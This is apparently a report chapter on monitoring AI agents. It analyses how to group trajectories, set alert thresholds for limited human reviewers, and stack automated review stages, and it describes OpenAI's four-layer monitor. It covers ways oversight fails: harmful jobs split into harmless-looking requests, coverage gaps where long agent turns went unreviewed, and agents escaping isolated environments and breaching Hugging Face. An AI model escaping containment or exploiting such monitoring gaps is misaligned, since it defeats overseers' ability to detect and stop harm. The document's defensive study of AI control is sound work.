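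They also ranked 1,500 planted accounts among about 1.68 million real ones. An investigator working down the list would have to inspect about 5,144 accounts to find half of the planted ones. About one in seven of those inspected would be planted, compared with one in 1,100 in a random sample. Ranking accounts simply by how often they took part needed only 907 inspections, but mainly because very few real customers had reviewed eight of the items.

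Guo and colleagues say their score can rank accounts for investigation but can't establish responsibility. The example company could apply the same idea by comparing each day's changes to a customer database with the usual pattern, then checking which users' agents were repeatedly active on the unusual days. Inspecting 5,144 accounts at an hour each would take the company's ten reviewers 86 days.

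### How many groups there are to search

The company might prefer not to choose groups at all and instead compare every trajectory with every other. As with pairs of steps within a run, the number of tests soon becomes unmanageable: n trajectories make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 make 499,500. Suppose that an automated test for suspicious links wrongly links one harmless pair in 1,000, and that it makes the same share of errors when it tests single trajectories or whole groups:

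| What the company tests | Tests a day | False flags a day |
|---|---|---|
| Each trajectory alone | 1,000 | 1 |
| Every pair from the same day | 499,500 | 500 |
| Every new pair within a 30-day window | 29.5 million | 29,500 |
| Pairs within 100 fixed groups of ten | 4,500 | 4.5 |
| The 100 fixed groups as wholes | 100 | 0.1 |

Reading both trajectories in a pair takes two hours, so the reviewers can resolve 30 links a day, but the search produces 500 false ones. If the errors were independent, 63% of harmless trajectories would be in at least one false link. The 1,000 trajectories also contain 166 million groups of three.

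Both split-up jobs and harmless work can produce clusters of linked trajectories. A job split into ten pieces contains 45 pairs, and ten trajectories all linked to one another would stand out if false links were scattered at random. But fifty harmless runs that format invoices from the same template could produce 1,225 links among themselves.

### Choosing the groups in advance

If the company fixes its groups before looking at any scores, the number of tests depends only on the number of groups. Suppose that harmless trajectory scores are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that harm raises ten trajectories by 1 point each. If all ten belong to one of 100 fixed groups, the company can add up the scores in each group, allow one false flag a day, and catch the harm 80% of the time. Adding up the scores in every possible pair would catch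 it only about 3% of the time at the same false-flag rate.

A falsely flagged group takes ten hours to read and a falsely flagged pair takes two, so the company could accept five false pairs for every false group in the same reading time. Even with this allowance, the search through pairs would catch the harm less than 10% of the time.

The 80% catch rate assumes that scores within a group are independent, which is doubtful when the same person assigns all the group's work. If those scores had a correlation of 0.3, the catch rate would fall to 25%. It also depends on the harmful trajectories being in the same group. If the ten harmful trajectories fell into ten different groups, the company would flag each of those groups only 2.2% of the time, compared with 1% for a harmless group.

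If the company groups trajectories in three ways, by user, by task and by target, it runs 300 tests instead of 100, and each test needs a false-positive rate only a third as high.

The information that defines a group should be hard for the user to change. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which investigates intrusions into cloud storage, groups log records by source address, access key, account and storage location. It avoids fields that the client's software fills in, because an intruder could use them to control the grouping. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends that developers attach a stable end-user identifier to every request, so that one customer's many users don't look like a single account.

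Grouping runs by user account works poorly when an opponent can open thousands of accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts in its distillation cases through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so even a correctly identified group of accounts contained innocent work.

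### What more harmless traffic does

Brown and colleagues report that their monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, but their catch rates don't clearly show this. The monitor's lead was 6 to 12 percentage points with ten harmless conversations per harmful one, and about 11 points with a hundred. The two comparisons also used different false-positive rates.

The advantage is still likely to narrow as clusters grow. Suppose a cluster contains 100 harmless requests, with scores on the same bell curve as before. Its five highest scores add up to about 10 on average. Five harmful requests that score 2.5 each add up to 12.5 and would stand out. In a cluster of 1,000 harmless requests, the five highest scores add up to about 14, so the same harmful requests would mostly go unnoticed. The company could raise the threshold for large clusters, which would prevent the extra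 false flags but not restore the lost detection. It could also divide the traffic into smaller clusters, but this might spread the attack across several of them.

The number of false flags also grows in proportion to harmless traffic. One test stream had 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, or a hundred harmless ones per harmful one. A false-positive rate of 1.5% means about 400 wrongly refused conversations, and the looser setting's 4.3% means about 1,170. The example company has roughly 10,000 harmless trajectories for each harmful one, a hundred times the ratio in the harder of the two tests. Brown and colleagues say their method helps most when the company can first filter out much of the harmless traffic.

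### Keeping the records

A company can compare only the trajectories it has kept. Before June 2026, some business customers used Claude under zero data retention, which meant Anthropic did not store their prompts or the model's answers. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* ended this for Anthropic's most capable models and required 30 days of storage, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's staff may read a conversation only if a system flags it for serious potential harm or the customer asks in writing. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.

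A thirty-day window is still short for a task done slowly. If someone split a task into ten pieces and ran one a week, the window would never hold more than five. A longer window would hold more pieces, but it would also increase the number of comparisons. A company could delete the text and keep only a short record, such as Magnet's ticks, but even a note that someone once produced part of a phishing kit is sensitive.

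Intruders can also steal stored prompts. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, reports that the security firm Dragos sent nearly 2 million bait prompts to AI providers and found that intruders had breached three of the providers. Someone tested the stolen cloud keys within hours.

Customers objected to the 30-day rule. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* reports that Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and that Booz Allen barred its staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many regulated firms wanted their own people to review flags, because the law restricts who may see legal files or drug safety reports.

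Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved towards automated checks on data that the customer controls. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* describes the system Anthropic began to release in November 2026. Customers still keep 30 days of records, but in their own cloud storage and under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the records periodically, and the customer receives the details of any alert. Anthropic learns of the alert but can't read the data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more.

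These systems reduce what the AI company's staff can see, but they also move auditing to the customers, who need their own reviewers. If an attack used passwords stolen from several customers, each customer would see only its own part of the attack. The AI company could compare the alerts, but its reviewers couldn't read the transcripts side by side unless the customers shared them.

### Innocent people in the groups

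Deployment-level auditing can also put innocent people under suspicion. Suppose the company tests each user's group every working day and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If the errors were independent, an innocent user would have a 92% chance of at least one false flag in a year of 250 working days. In practice, the flags would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as the engineers whose legitimate work filled Snowflake's queue. A clustering monitor would tend to group such work and add up its suspicion scores, so a security engineer could come under review because colleagues had made similar requests.

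True flags also expose innocent users. If a cluster of 50 trajectories contains ten harmful ones, a full audit means reading the 40 harmless ones too. Reviewers could read only the highest-scoring requests, as the language model in Brown and colleagues' system does. That would expose fewer people, but reviewers would miss the ordinary work that might explain why a request looked suspicious.

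## Setting the threshold when reviewers can be overloaded

The same ten reviewers handle a monitor's flags whether it scores steps, whole runs or groups of accounts. They can audit 60 trajectories a day, so the company has to decide how suspicious a trajectory must look before a reviewer spends an hour on it. If the threshold is too high, harmful runs pass while reviewers have hours to spare, but if it is too low, reviewers get more flags than they can read and may find less harm than they would with fewer flags.

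### Flagging more and finding less

Suppose, as before, that harmful and harmless trajectories have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with the harmful average two standard deviations higher. Suppose also that reviewers recognise every harmful trajectory they open. The last two columns give the effective detection rate, which depends on the order in which reviewers read the flags.

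| Harmless trajectories flagged | Flags a day | Harmful trajectories flagged | Found, reading in arbitrary order | Found, reading highest scores first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 6% | 60 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 10% | 100 | 76% | 46% | 67% |
| 20% | 200 | 88% | 26% | 67% |
| 50% | 500 | 98% | 12% | 67% |

With 200 flags and 60 audits, the reviewers open 30% of the flags. If they pick them by arrival time or file name, they open 26% of all harmful trajectories (30% of the 88% that the monitor flagged). The monitor flags more harmful trajectories than it did at the 6% setting, but the reviewers find less than half as many.

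If reviewers start with the highest scores instead, the loss disappears, because the 60 highest-scoring trajectories are the same 60 that the monitor would have flagged at the 6% setting. The other 140 flags go unread. Once the threshold is low enough to fill the reviewers' day, lowering it further doesn't change which trajectories they read.

Ranking requires a full list of scores, and at ten in the morning nobody knows whether a higher score will arrive at four in the afternoon. The reviewers could work on yesterday's trajectories, which delays every audit by up to a day, or they could always open the highest-scoring trajectory so far and accept some mistakes.

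Reviewers might also try to hurry through all 200 flags, spending 18 minutes on each audit, or about half a second per step. This would catch more harmful trajectories than reading the top 60 properly only if reviewers recognised harm at least 77% as often in 18 minutes as in an hour. There is little to gain from hurrying, because the 140 extra flags contain only about a fifth of the harmful trajectories.

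### A queue that never empties

Many teams carry unread flags over to the next day. At 200 flags and 60 audits a day, the backlog grows by 140 flags a day. After 20 working days it contains 2,800 flags, or 47 days of work. If reviewers take the oldest flags first, they eventually reach every flag, but the wait keeps growing, and they don't open a flag from day 30 until day 100. If they take the newest first, they open 30% of the flags promptly and never reach the rest.

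Even a threshold that produces exactly 60 flags a day on average lets a backlog build up. The daily number typically varies by seven or eight either way. On a quiet day the reviewers run out of work, and they can't save the spare hours for a busy one. The backlog therefore grows to about 90 flags on average after 250 working days, and it has no upper limit. At an average of 55 flags a day, the reviewers would carry over only about two flags a night, and the monitor would flag 66% of harmful trajectories instead of 67%.

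That much slack doesn't protect against bursts of false flags. If a new kind of job produced 300 extra in one day, reviewers with five spare audits a day would need 60 working days to clear them. The company needs a rule for such days, such as ranking the whole backlog together and deleting flags nobody has reviewed within a week.

Review can lag well behind events even without a crisis. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm whose trainers scored recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent. For half of a batch, the trainers signed off on their scores about seven days after the interview. That delay may be acceptable for judging an agent's manners, but it is far too long if the agent is leaking data.

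### Filling the budget or weighing the cost

The company can choose its threshold in two ways. The first is to fill a fixed review budget by finding the score that only 6% of harmless runs reach. This requires a sample of harmless runs but no estimate of how common or severe harm is. Pramod and colleagues say that companies choose their settings this way because their review capacity fixes the false-positive rate.

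Alternatively, the company can weigh the cost of each audit against the harm it might avert. Decision curve analysis, the medical method described earlier, does this with a quantity called net benefit. *Preparing for the bedside*, which adapts a model that predicts depression after childbirth for use in a health system, gives the formula

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p),

where n is the number of people, TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and p is the break-even probability. For the company, that is the probability of harm at which an audit just pays for itself. If an audit costs $100 and finding a harmful trajectory averts $1 million of damage, p is one in 10,000.

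With the bell curves above, a trajectory that scores x standard deviations above the harmless average has its odds of harm multiplied by e^(2x − 2). The odds start at 1 to 9,999. The best threshold is the score at which they reach the break-even point:

| Damage averted per find | Threshold score | Flags a day | Reviewers needed | Harmful trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2.15 | 16 | 3 | 44% |
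| $1 million | 1.00 | 159 | 27 | 84% |
| $10 million | −0.15 | 560 | 94 | 98% |

The table shows how much the cost method depends on guesses. If harm were ten times rarer than the company thinks, the $1 million case would move to the first row, and the number of reviewers would fall from 27 to three.

The company can weigh costs to decide how many reviewers to hire, and fill the budget to decide how to use the ones it has. By the cost method, 60 audits a day is the right number if a find averts about $330,000. If a find averts $1 million, the right number is 159, which would take 27 reviewers, but the gain from hiring them is modest. Auditing all 159 is worth about $68,000 a day after costs, compared with about $61,000 for auditing only the top 60.

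A company that set the threshold by cost but kept ten reviewers would have 159 flags but could audit only 60. If the reviewers read them in arbitrary order, they would find 32% of harmful trajectories instead of 67%. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review of software that warns of life-threatening infections, likewise recommends that hospitals base the warning threshold on their beds and staff as well as the model's accuracy.

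### When too many runs get the top score

Both methods assume that the company can set the threshold wherever it likes. But if a monitor gives scores from 1 to 10 and a quarter of harmless trajectories get a 10, every threshold that flags anything flags at least a quarter of the harmless trajectories. Pramod and colleagues call this share the saturation floor in their October 2026 benchmark. If the floor is above the share that reviewers can handle, no threshold that flags anything fits the budget.

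Ranking doesn't help either, because the trajectories at the top are tied. Suppose the company's monitor separates harmful trajectories from harmless ones as well as before, but gives a 10 to the most suspicious quarter of harmless trajectories and to every harmful one that looks at least as suspicious. It flags 91% of harmful trajectories this way, but the reviewers can open only 60 of the 250 trajectories tied at 10, so they find 22% of the harmful ones.

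Floors in the benchmark were sometimes far higher than that. Pramod and colleagues allowed monitors to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. In one test, a tool's output contained planted instructions, and the harmless transcripts were those in which the agent refused to follow them. A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged its intent couldn't flag fewer than 63% of these harmless transcripts, and another couldn't go below 86%. Both reacted to the planted text, which was present whether or not the agent obeyed it. When the same model rated the agent's current action instead, it caught 99.7% of the harmful transcripts within the 10% limit.

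A different design used one role to read untrusted text and another to give the verdict. In tests of detecting harmful jobs that a user had split into smaller requests, it gave about a quarter of harmless transcripts the top score. Pramod and colleagues traced most of these errors to the first role's summary, which biased the second toward finding harm.

Averaging several scores can break ties. If a monitor randomly gives a harmless step a 10 half the time, the average of five attempts is 10 only 3% of the time. But the benchmark already averaged five attempts for the monitors with floors of 63% and 86%. Each harmless transcript counted in those floors must have contained a message that received the top score on all five attempts, so more attempts would probably not have helped much, though asking the monitor a clearer question did.

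Longer trajectories also raise the floor, because under the maximum rule a single top-scoring step gives the whole trajectory the top score. To keep the number of harmless 2,000-step trajectories with the top score below 60 a day, the monitor must give that score to at most about three in 100,000 harmless steps, assuming independent errors. A company can check this before hiring reviewers by counting how many harmless trajectories share the highest score.

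### False alarms in hospitals and security centres

A ranked queue with some slack keeps runs from being reviewed in arbitrary order or delayed endlessly, but reviewers still have to read hundreds of harmless runs for every harmful one. People who work with unreliable alarms may start to ignore them, a problem hospital staff call alarm fatigue.

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five adult intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors sounded 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. The false alarm rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, which is rapidly fatal, to 97% for one kind of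 slow heartbeat.

The false alarms were also unevenly distributed. One patient, whose heart's electrical signal was weak in most sensor readings, set off 45% of the alarms that the nurses checked. Another had an irregular heartbeat averaging 130 to 135 beats a minute, while the alarm for a fast heart rate was at the hospital's standard setting of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days.

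This pattern probably applies well to agents, since false flags also cluster in certain runs and kinds of task. A company could often remove more false flags by fixing the one job that causes them than by raising the threshold for every job. But Drew and colleagues counted alarms and did not measure how nurses responded, so their figures can't show that false alarms make people miss real ones.

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours and measured how quickly they responded to alarms. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly to an alarm when the same patient had produced more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. The sample was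 too small to adjust for workload, so the nurses may have been slower because patients with many alarms also kept them busier.

The same group later filmed 38 nurses for 551 hours. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, according to Becker's Hospital Review's summary. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that response times rose by 15% with every hour of a nurse's shift. But nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for others. They still distinguished between kinds of alarm even though almost all the alarms were useless, and reviewers working from a ranked queue would need to do the same.

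The link between the number of alarms and fatigue is less certain than the term "alarm fatigue" suggests. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports a lack of evidence on its exact size. In a survey of 70 intensive care nurses in Germany, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* found no significant difference in reported fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. Hospital alarms also interrupt people, while a reviewer's flags wait in a list, so the effect of tiredness late in a shift seems more likely to carry over to reviewers than the effect of noise.

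Security analysts' work is closer to auditing agents, because they read logs and decide whether an event was legitimate. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security centres and interviewed 21 in seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. Other estimates ranged from one real threat in every 100 alerts to one in four.

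The analysts also said that most of these "false" alarms were what one of them called benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detected what it was looking for but the activity had a business reason. One customer sold a folding side table known as a drop table. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The analysts couldn't switch the alarm off without missing real attacks. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, as with the authorised work in Snowflake's queue.

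These interviews describe what analysts think of their alarms, but do not test how often the analysts judge them correctly. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could seldom give a correct reason. The figure is a rough guide at best, because there were only 12 participants and they knew that researchers were watching.

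### How rarity affects the people who search

Reviewers may miss harm because it is rare, even when they aren't tired or rushed. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found this "low-prevalence effect" in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in luggage and signs of cancer.

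Experts at work show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in one session, so that half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The comparison isn't perfect, because the later session was an experiment in which no patient's treatment depended on the answer.

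*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to examine why people miss more targets when targets are rare. It found a large shift toward demanding more evidence before reporting a target, but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other things. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign of publication bias.

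The shift was greater when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Agent reviewers rarely find out that a run they cleared was harmful, so the effect may be weaker for them. It could even reverse. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people who sorted items without feedback broadened their idea of a rare category as its members disappeared. Reviewers who hardly ever see real harm might similarly start reporting trivial oversteps.

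The company probably can't avoid the problem by flagging less. One flag in 900 is true at the 6% setting, and one in 270 at the 1% setting. Both proportions are far below the range that researchers have studied well, since most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined had targets in 2% to 5% of cases. To make even one flag in 100 true, the company would have to raise its threshold until the monitor flagged only 18% of harmful trajectories. Wolfe's volunteers still missed 30% of targets when one case in 100 contained a target.

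One data set that does cover such low rates comes from a luggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If reviewers of agent runs behaved like these players, raising the threshold could greatly improve detection. But the players had plenty of other forbidden items to find, so the result may show that people look for the kinds of item they are used to finding. In that case, staged examples in the reviewers' queue would help mainly with the kinds of harm the company had thought to stage.

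Remedies have a mixed record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several methods, including slowing searchers down and having them work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also caused more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases worked no better than having two people read each image.

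All these searches are much shorter than an hour-long audit. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people often respond too quickly when targets are rare, and that they miss far fewer if they can correct their last answer. A reviewer who writes a report after an hour has many chances to reconsider. But *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. A reviewer's attention has more time to wander during an hour of reading ordinary log entries than during a search of a single picture.

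### People who review agents' work

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged whether 40 data analyses written by agents contained major errors of method. Three reviewers judged each analysis, and their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts therefore disagree about agents' work even when they are not overloaded, though the soundness of an analysis is more a matter of opinion than whether an agent deleted a backup.

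*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) shows how easily reviewing labels can turn into approving them. One of the paper's authors reviewed 90 records of agent runs with the automatic labels visible. For 67 of them, the reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question separately. The reviewer and the automatic labels agreed 100% of the time on whether the agent's answer was correct, and all of that agreement came from those 67 confirmations. The paper warns that this procedure favours agreement. A reviewer with 60 flags and a suggested verdict on each has a strong reason to do the same.

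Hiding the automatic verdicts from the reviewer makes for a better test, but *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) did this with only one person and 30 transcripts. In one disagreement, the reviewer had ignored some file edits as unimportant, although the written rule counted any edit. The paper concludes that the reviewer had misread the rule. Counting that case as a monitor's false positive would have been wrong, so a company that measures precision from reviewers' verdicts also needs to check the reviewers.

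In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a study from a related field, five people reviewed AI-made video advertisements. One of them and a newcomer then reviewed half of the advertisements with the machine's findings hidden. The returning reviewer lost attention and marked far fewer scenes than the newcomer. With the findings visible, the same reviewer had marked 59% of scenes, close to the 64% that colleagues marked on the same advertisements.

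None of these studies gave the same reviewers different numbers of flags and compared how much harm they recognised. The company needs that comparison to choose its threshold.

### A low threshold or a high one

Security analysts give reasons for both low and high thresholds. Some told Alahmadi and colleagues that they forward every suspicious alarm to be safe, partly because their employer could be fined for missing something. Tool makers similarly write loose detection rules so that the rules still work when an attack changes. Other analysts said that if a rule fires constantly, "nobody's got the time to review all of them". Alahmadi and colleagues cite the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. The company's new detection system caught the malicious software and analysts in Bangalore forwarded the alarm, but the team in Minneapolis ignored it.

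For agents, the case for a low threshold is strongest when harm is diffuse. Suppose diffuse harm raises a trajectory's score by one standard deviation on average, and concentrated harm raises it by four. The table compares a strict threshold that produces 10 flags a day with a loose one that produces 60. The last column shows how much better reviewers must be at recognising harm under the strict threshold to find as much harm as they would under the loose one.

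| Rise in a harmful trajectory's average score | Flagged at 10 a day | Flagged at 60 a day | Improvement in recognition needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (diffuse) | 9% | 29% | 3.1 times |
| 2 | 37% | 67% | 1.8 times |
| 4 (concentrated) | 95% | 99% | 1.04 times |

With concentrated harm, the strict setting loses almost nothing and gives reviewers six hours per flag instead of one, so it would be the better choice if their judgement improved even slightly. With diffuse harm, their judgement would have to become three times as good. In Wolfe's experiment, making targets fifty times as common raised the share that people found only from 70% to 93%, a factor of 1.3. The strict setting makes the share of true flags only about 1.9 times as high for diffuse harm, so most of the improvement would have to come from the extra time and from reviewers' belief in the alarm.

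A low threshold can also make a flag come too early, which the table doesn't show. Most of the monitors in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues caught 78% to 96% of harmful transcripts on jobs that users had split into harmless-looking requests. But the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm in only 14% to 50% of those transcripts. Nearly all the other first flags came earlier, often on preparatory steps. A reviewer who opened such a run immediately might see nothing wrong and clear it.

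The company can set different thresholds for different kinds of work. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend heavier monitoring where the stakes are higher, so an agent that summarises meeting notes needs less than one that checks loan applications. Suppose again that 80% of harm occurs in the 100 trajectories a day that can change live customer systems. The best way to use 60 audits is then to set a loose threshold for those trajectories, which produces about 41 flags, and a strict one for the other 900, which produces about 19. Together, these thresholds flag 87% of harmful trajectories, compared with 67% for a single threshold. If harm is instead equally likely in every trajectory, the same two thresholds flag only 54%.

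Within each group of jobs, the choice depends on how often reviewers recognise harm when they are busy. In the middle row of the table, if they recognise more than 55% of harmful runs at 60 flags a day, the strict setting can't be the better choice, because even perfect reviewers would not be 1.8 times as good as that. For diffuse harm, the limit is 32%.

The company can measure how often reviewers recognise harmful runs by slipping staged ones into the queue, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. If one flag in 100 is staged, 20 staged runs take about 33 working days at 60 flags a day. If reviewers recognise 16 of the 20, their true rate is probably above 56%, which favours the loose setting. The test tends to overstate the rate somewhat, because staged runs make harm about ten times as common in the queue as it normally is. If reviewers recognise only eight, the company has to repeat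 the test at 10 flags a day, which takes 200 working days with the same proportion of staged runs.

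## Automated review between the monitor and the human

The company can also put a second automated reviewer between the monitor and its staff. The monitor reads every trajectory quickly and has a low threshold for flagging. The second reviewer, usually an AI model with more time to reason, reads only what the monitor flagged and decides which runs a person should spend an hour reviewing.

Suppose the monitor flags 20% of harmless trajectories and 88% of harmful ones, and the second stage passes on 30% of the harmless trajectories it receives and 90% of the harmful ones. People then see 6% of harmless trajectories (30% of 20%), which fills their 60 audits a day, and 79% of harmful ones (90% of 88%). With the monitor alone, the same 60 audits covered 67% of harmful trajectories. Adding the second stage therefore catches one extra harmful trajectory about every 12 weeks. Precision changes little,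 from one harmful trajectory in 900 audits to one in 760.

The gain depends on how the work is divided between the two stages. Throughout the table, the reviewers' load is about 60 trajectories a day. The calculation assumes that the second stage's scores also follow bell curves and that its errors are unrelated to the monitor's.

| Harmless trajectories the monitor flags | Trajectories the second stage reads a day | Share of harmless ones it passes on | Harmful trajectories that reach people |
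|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | none | – | 67% |
| 10% | 100 | 60% | 75% |
| 20% | 200 | 30% | 79% |
| 50% | 500 | 12% | 72% |
| 100% (no monitor) | 1,000 | 6% | 60% |

On its own, this second stage is worse than the monitor at identifying harmful trajectories. The two catch more together than either does alone because they make different mistakes. If the second stage read all 1,000 trajectories and the company combined both scores, 87% of the harmful ones would reach human reviewers, but the second stage would have five times as much to read.

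### When another stage adds nothing

If the second stage only applies the monitor's judgement more strictly, it keeps the 60 flagged trajectories with the highest scores. Those contain 67% of the harmful ones, so there is no gain. If it confirms every flag, human reviewers receive all 200 trajectories, as they would without it. If it repeats the monitor's judgement on half of the trajectories and judges the rest independently, detection is about 73%.

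A second stage can repeat the first stage's judgment because it reads the first stage's conclusions. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, one role's summary biased the role that gave the verdict. A second stage that reads the original record avoids this error.

Each stage also discards some harmful trajectories, which never reach the later stages. Suppose the company adds a third stage that again passes on 30% of harmless trajectories and 90% of harmful ones. People would get about 18 flags a day and could spend more than three hours on each, but they would see only 71% of the harmful trajectories. If they recognise 70% of the harmful trajectories they audit for an hour, they would have to recognise at least 78% in the longer audits to catch as many as they did without the third stage. With a fourth stage, 64% of harmful trajectories would reach people, fewer than with the monitor alone.

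The first stage therefore needs a low miss rate, which is practical only if something cheaper than a person handles its false positives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described what happens otherwise in a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic wants its filters for dangerous biology to miss almost nothing, and after months of work they still produce so many false positives that biologists joke about them.

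### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. NDTV Profit and Diario TI describe the system that the company set out on 29 October. It has four layers, which use little computing power at the start and more on the cases that remain:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, like the one Raghav trained. OpenAI tunes them to miss as little as possible and accepts the false alarms.
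- Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, check what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. One version looks for security incidents that may need intervention, and another looks for behaviour that merits research.
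- Layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents. A security investigator, also automated, then decides whether to alert a person. OpenAI uses this layer for sensitive work such as training runs, evaluations and internal coding.

Outside these sensitive areas, the layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly.

OpenAI does not use the probes on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its most advanced models, or on its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. The model reviewer receives all of this traffic, which costs more but removes one source of misses. It runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

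METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research tested the earlier version of the system in July and August. According to Diario TI, they found that the monitor ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so a long turn could go unreviewed until it ended. About 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have escaped review between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems the two groups found.

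Incomplete coverage has the same effect as a stage that discards trajectories at random. If a tenth of the example company's runs never reached the monitor, its two stages would catch 71% of harmful trajectories instead of 79%.

### How quickly a person hears of it

When paging is on, OpenAI's most urgent alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert. False alarms still limit when OpenAI can page people, even after several layers of automated review. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page a responder at any hour. Alerts from other work trigger pages during working hours, except for internal Codex traffic, where paging is off. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically. OpenAI is also building a safeguard that would pause the work if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

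OpenAI tested the system's speed by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. The new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after first leaving it. But OpenAI had strengthened the monitors because of this incident, so their success on the recording is weak evidence of how they would perform in a new one.

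A replay also doesn't test whether anyone would have responded. The incident began in internal evaluations, where alerts page people only during working hours under the October rules. An alert on a Friday evening could have waited about 60 hours, unless the system had paused the agents automatically.

A live case in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened their containment. However, this was a single success, in the only kind of work with round-the-clock paging. OpenAI's account includes no detection rates, and neither this catch nor its alert counts in March can show how many cases the monitors missed.

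### What the random 5% can measure

OpenAI is still testing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it has the model reviewer check a random 5% of the traffic that the probes clear.

Such a sample does little for detection. The example company's monitor misses 12% of harmful trajectories, so a 5% sample would recover at most 0.6% of all harmful trajectories. But it lets the company estimate how much its first stage misses, because each harmful case in the sample represents about 20 in the cleared traffic. Suppose that later review confirms 140 cases of overreach among a first stage's flags and three in the random sample. The best estimate is that the first stage missed 60 cases and caught 70% of the total. Because the sample contained only three cases, the true share caught could be anywhere from 44% to 92%.

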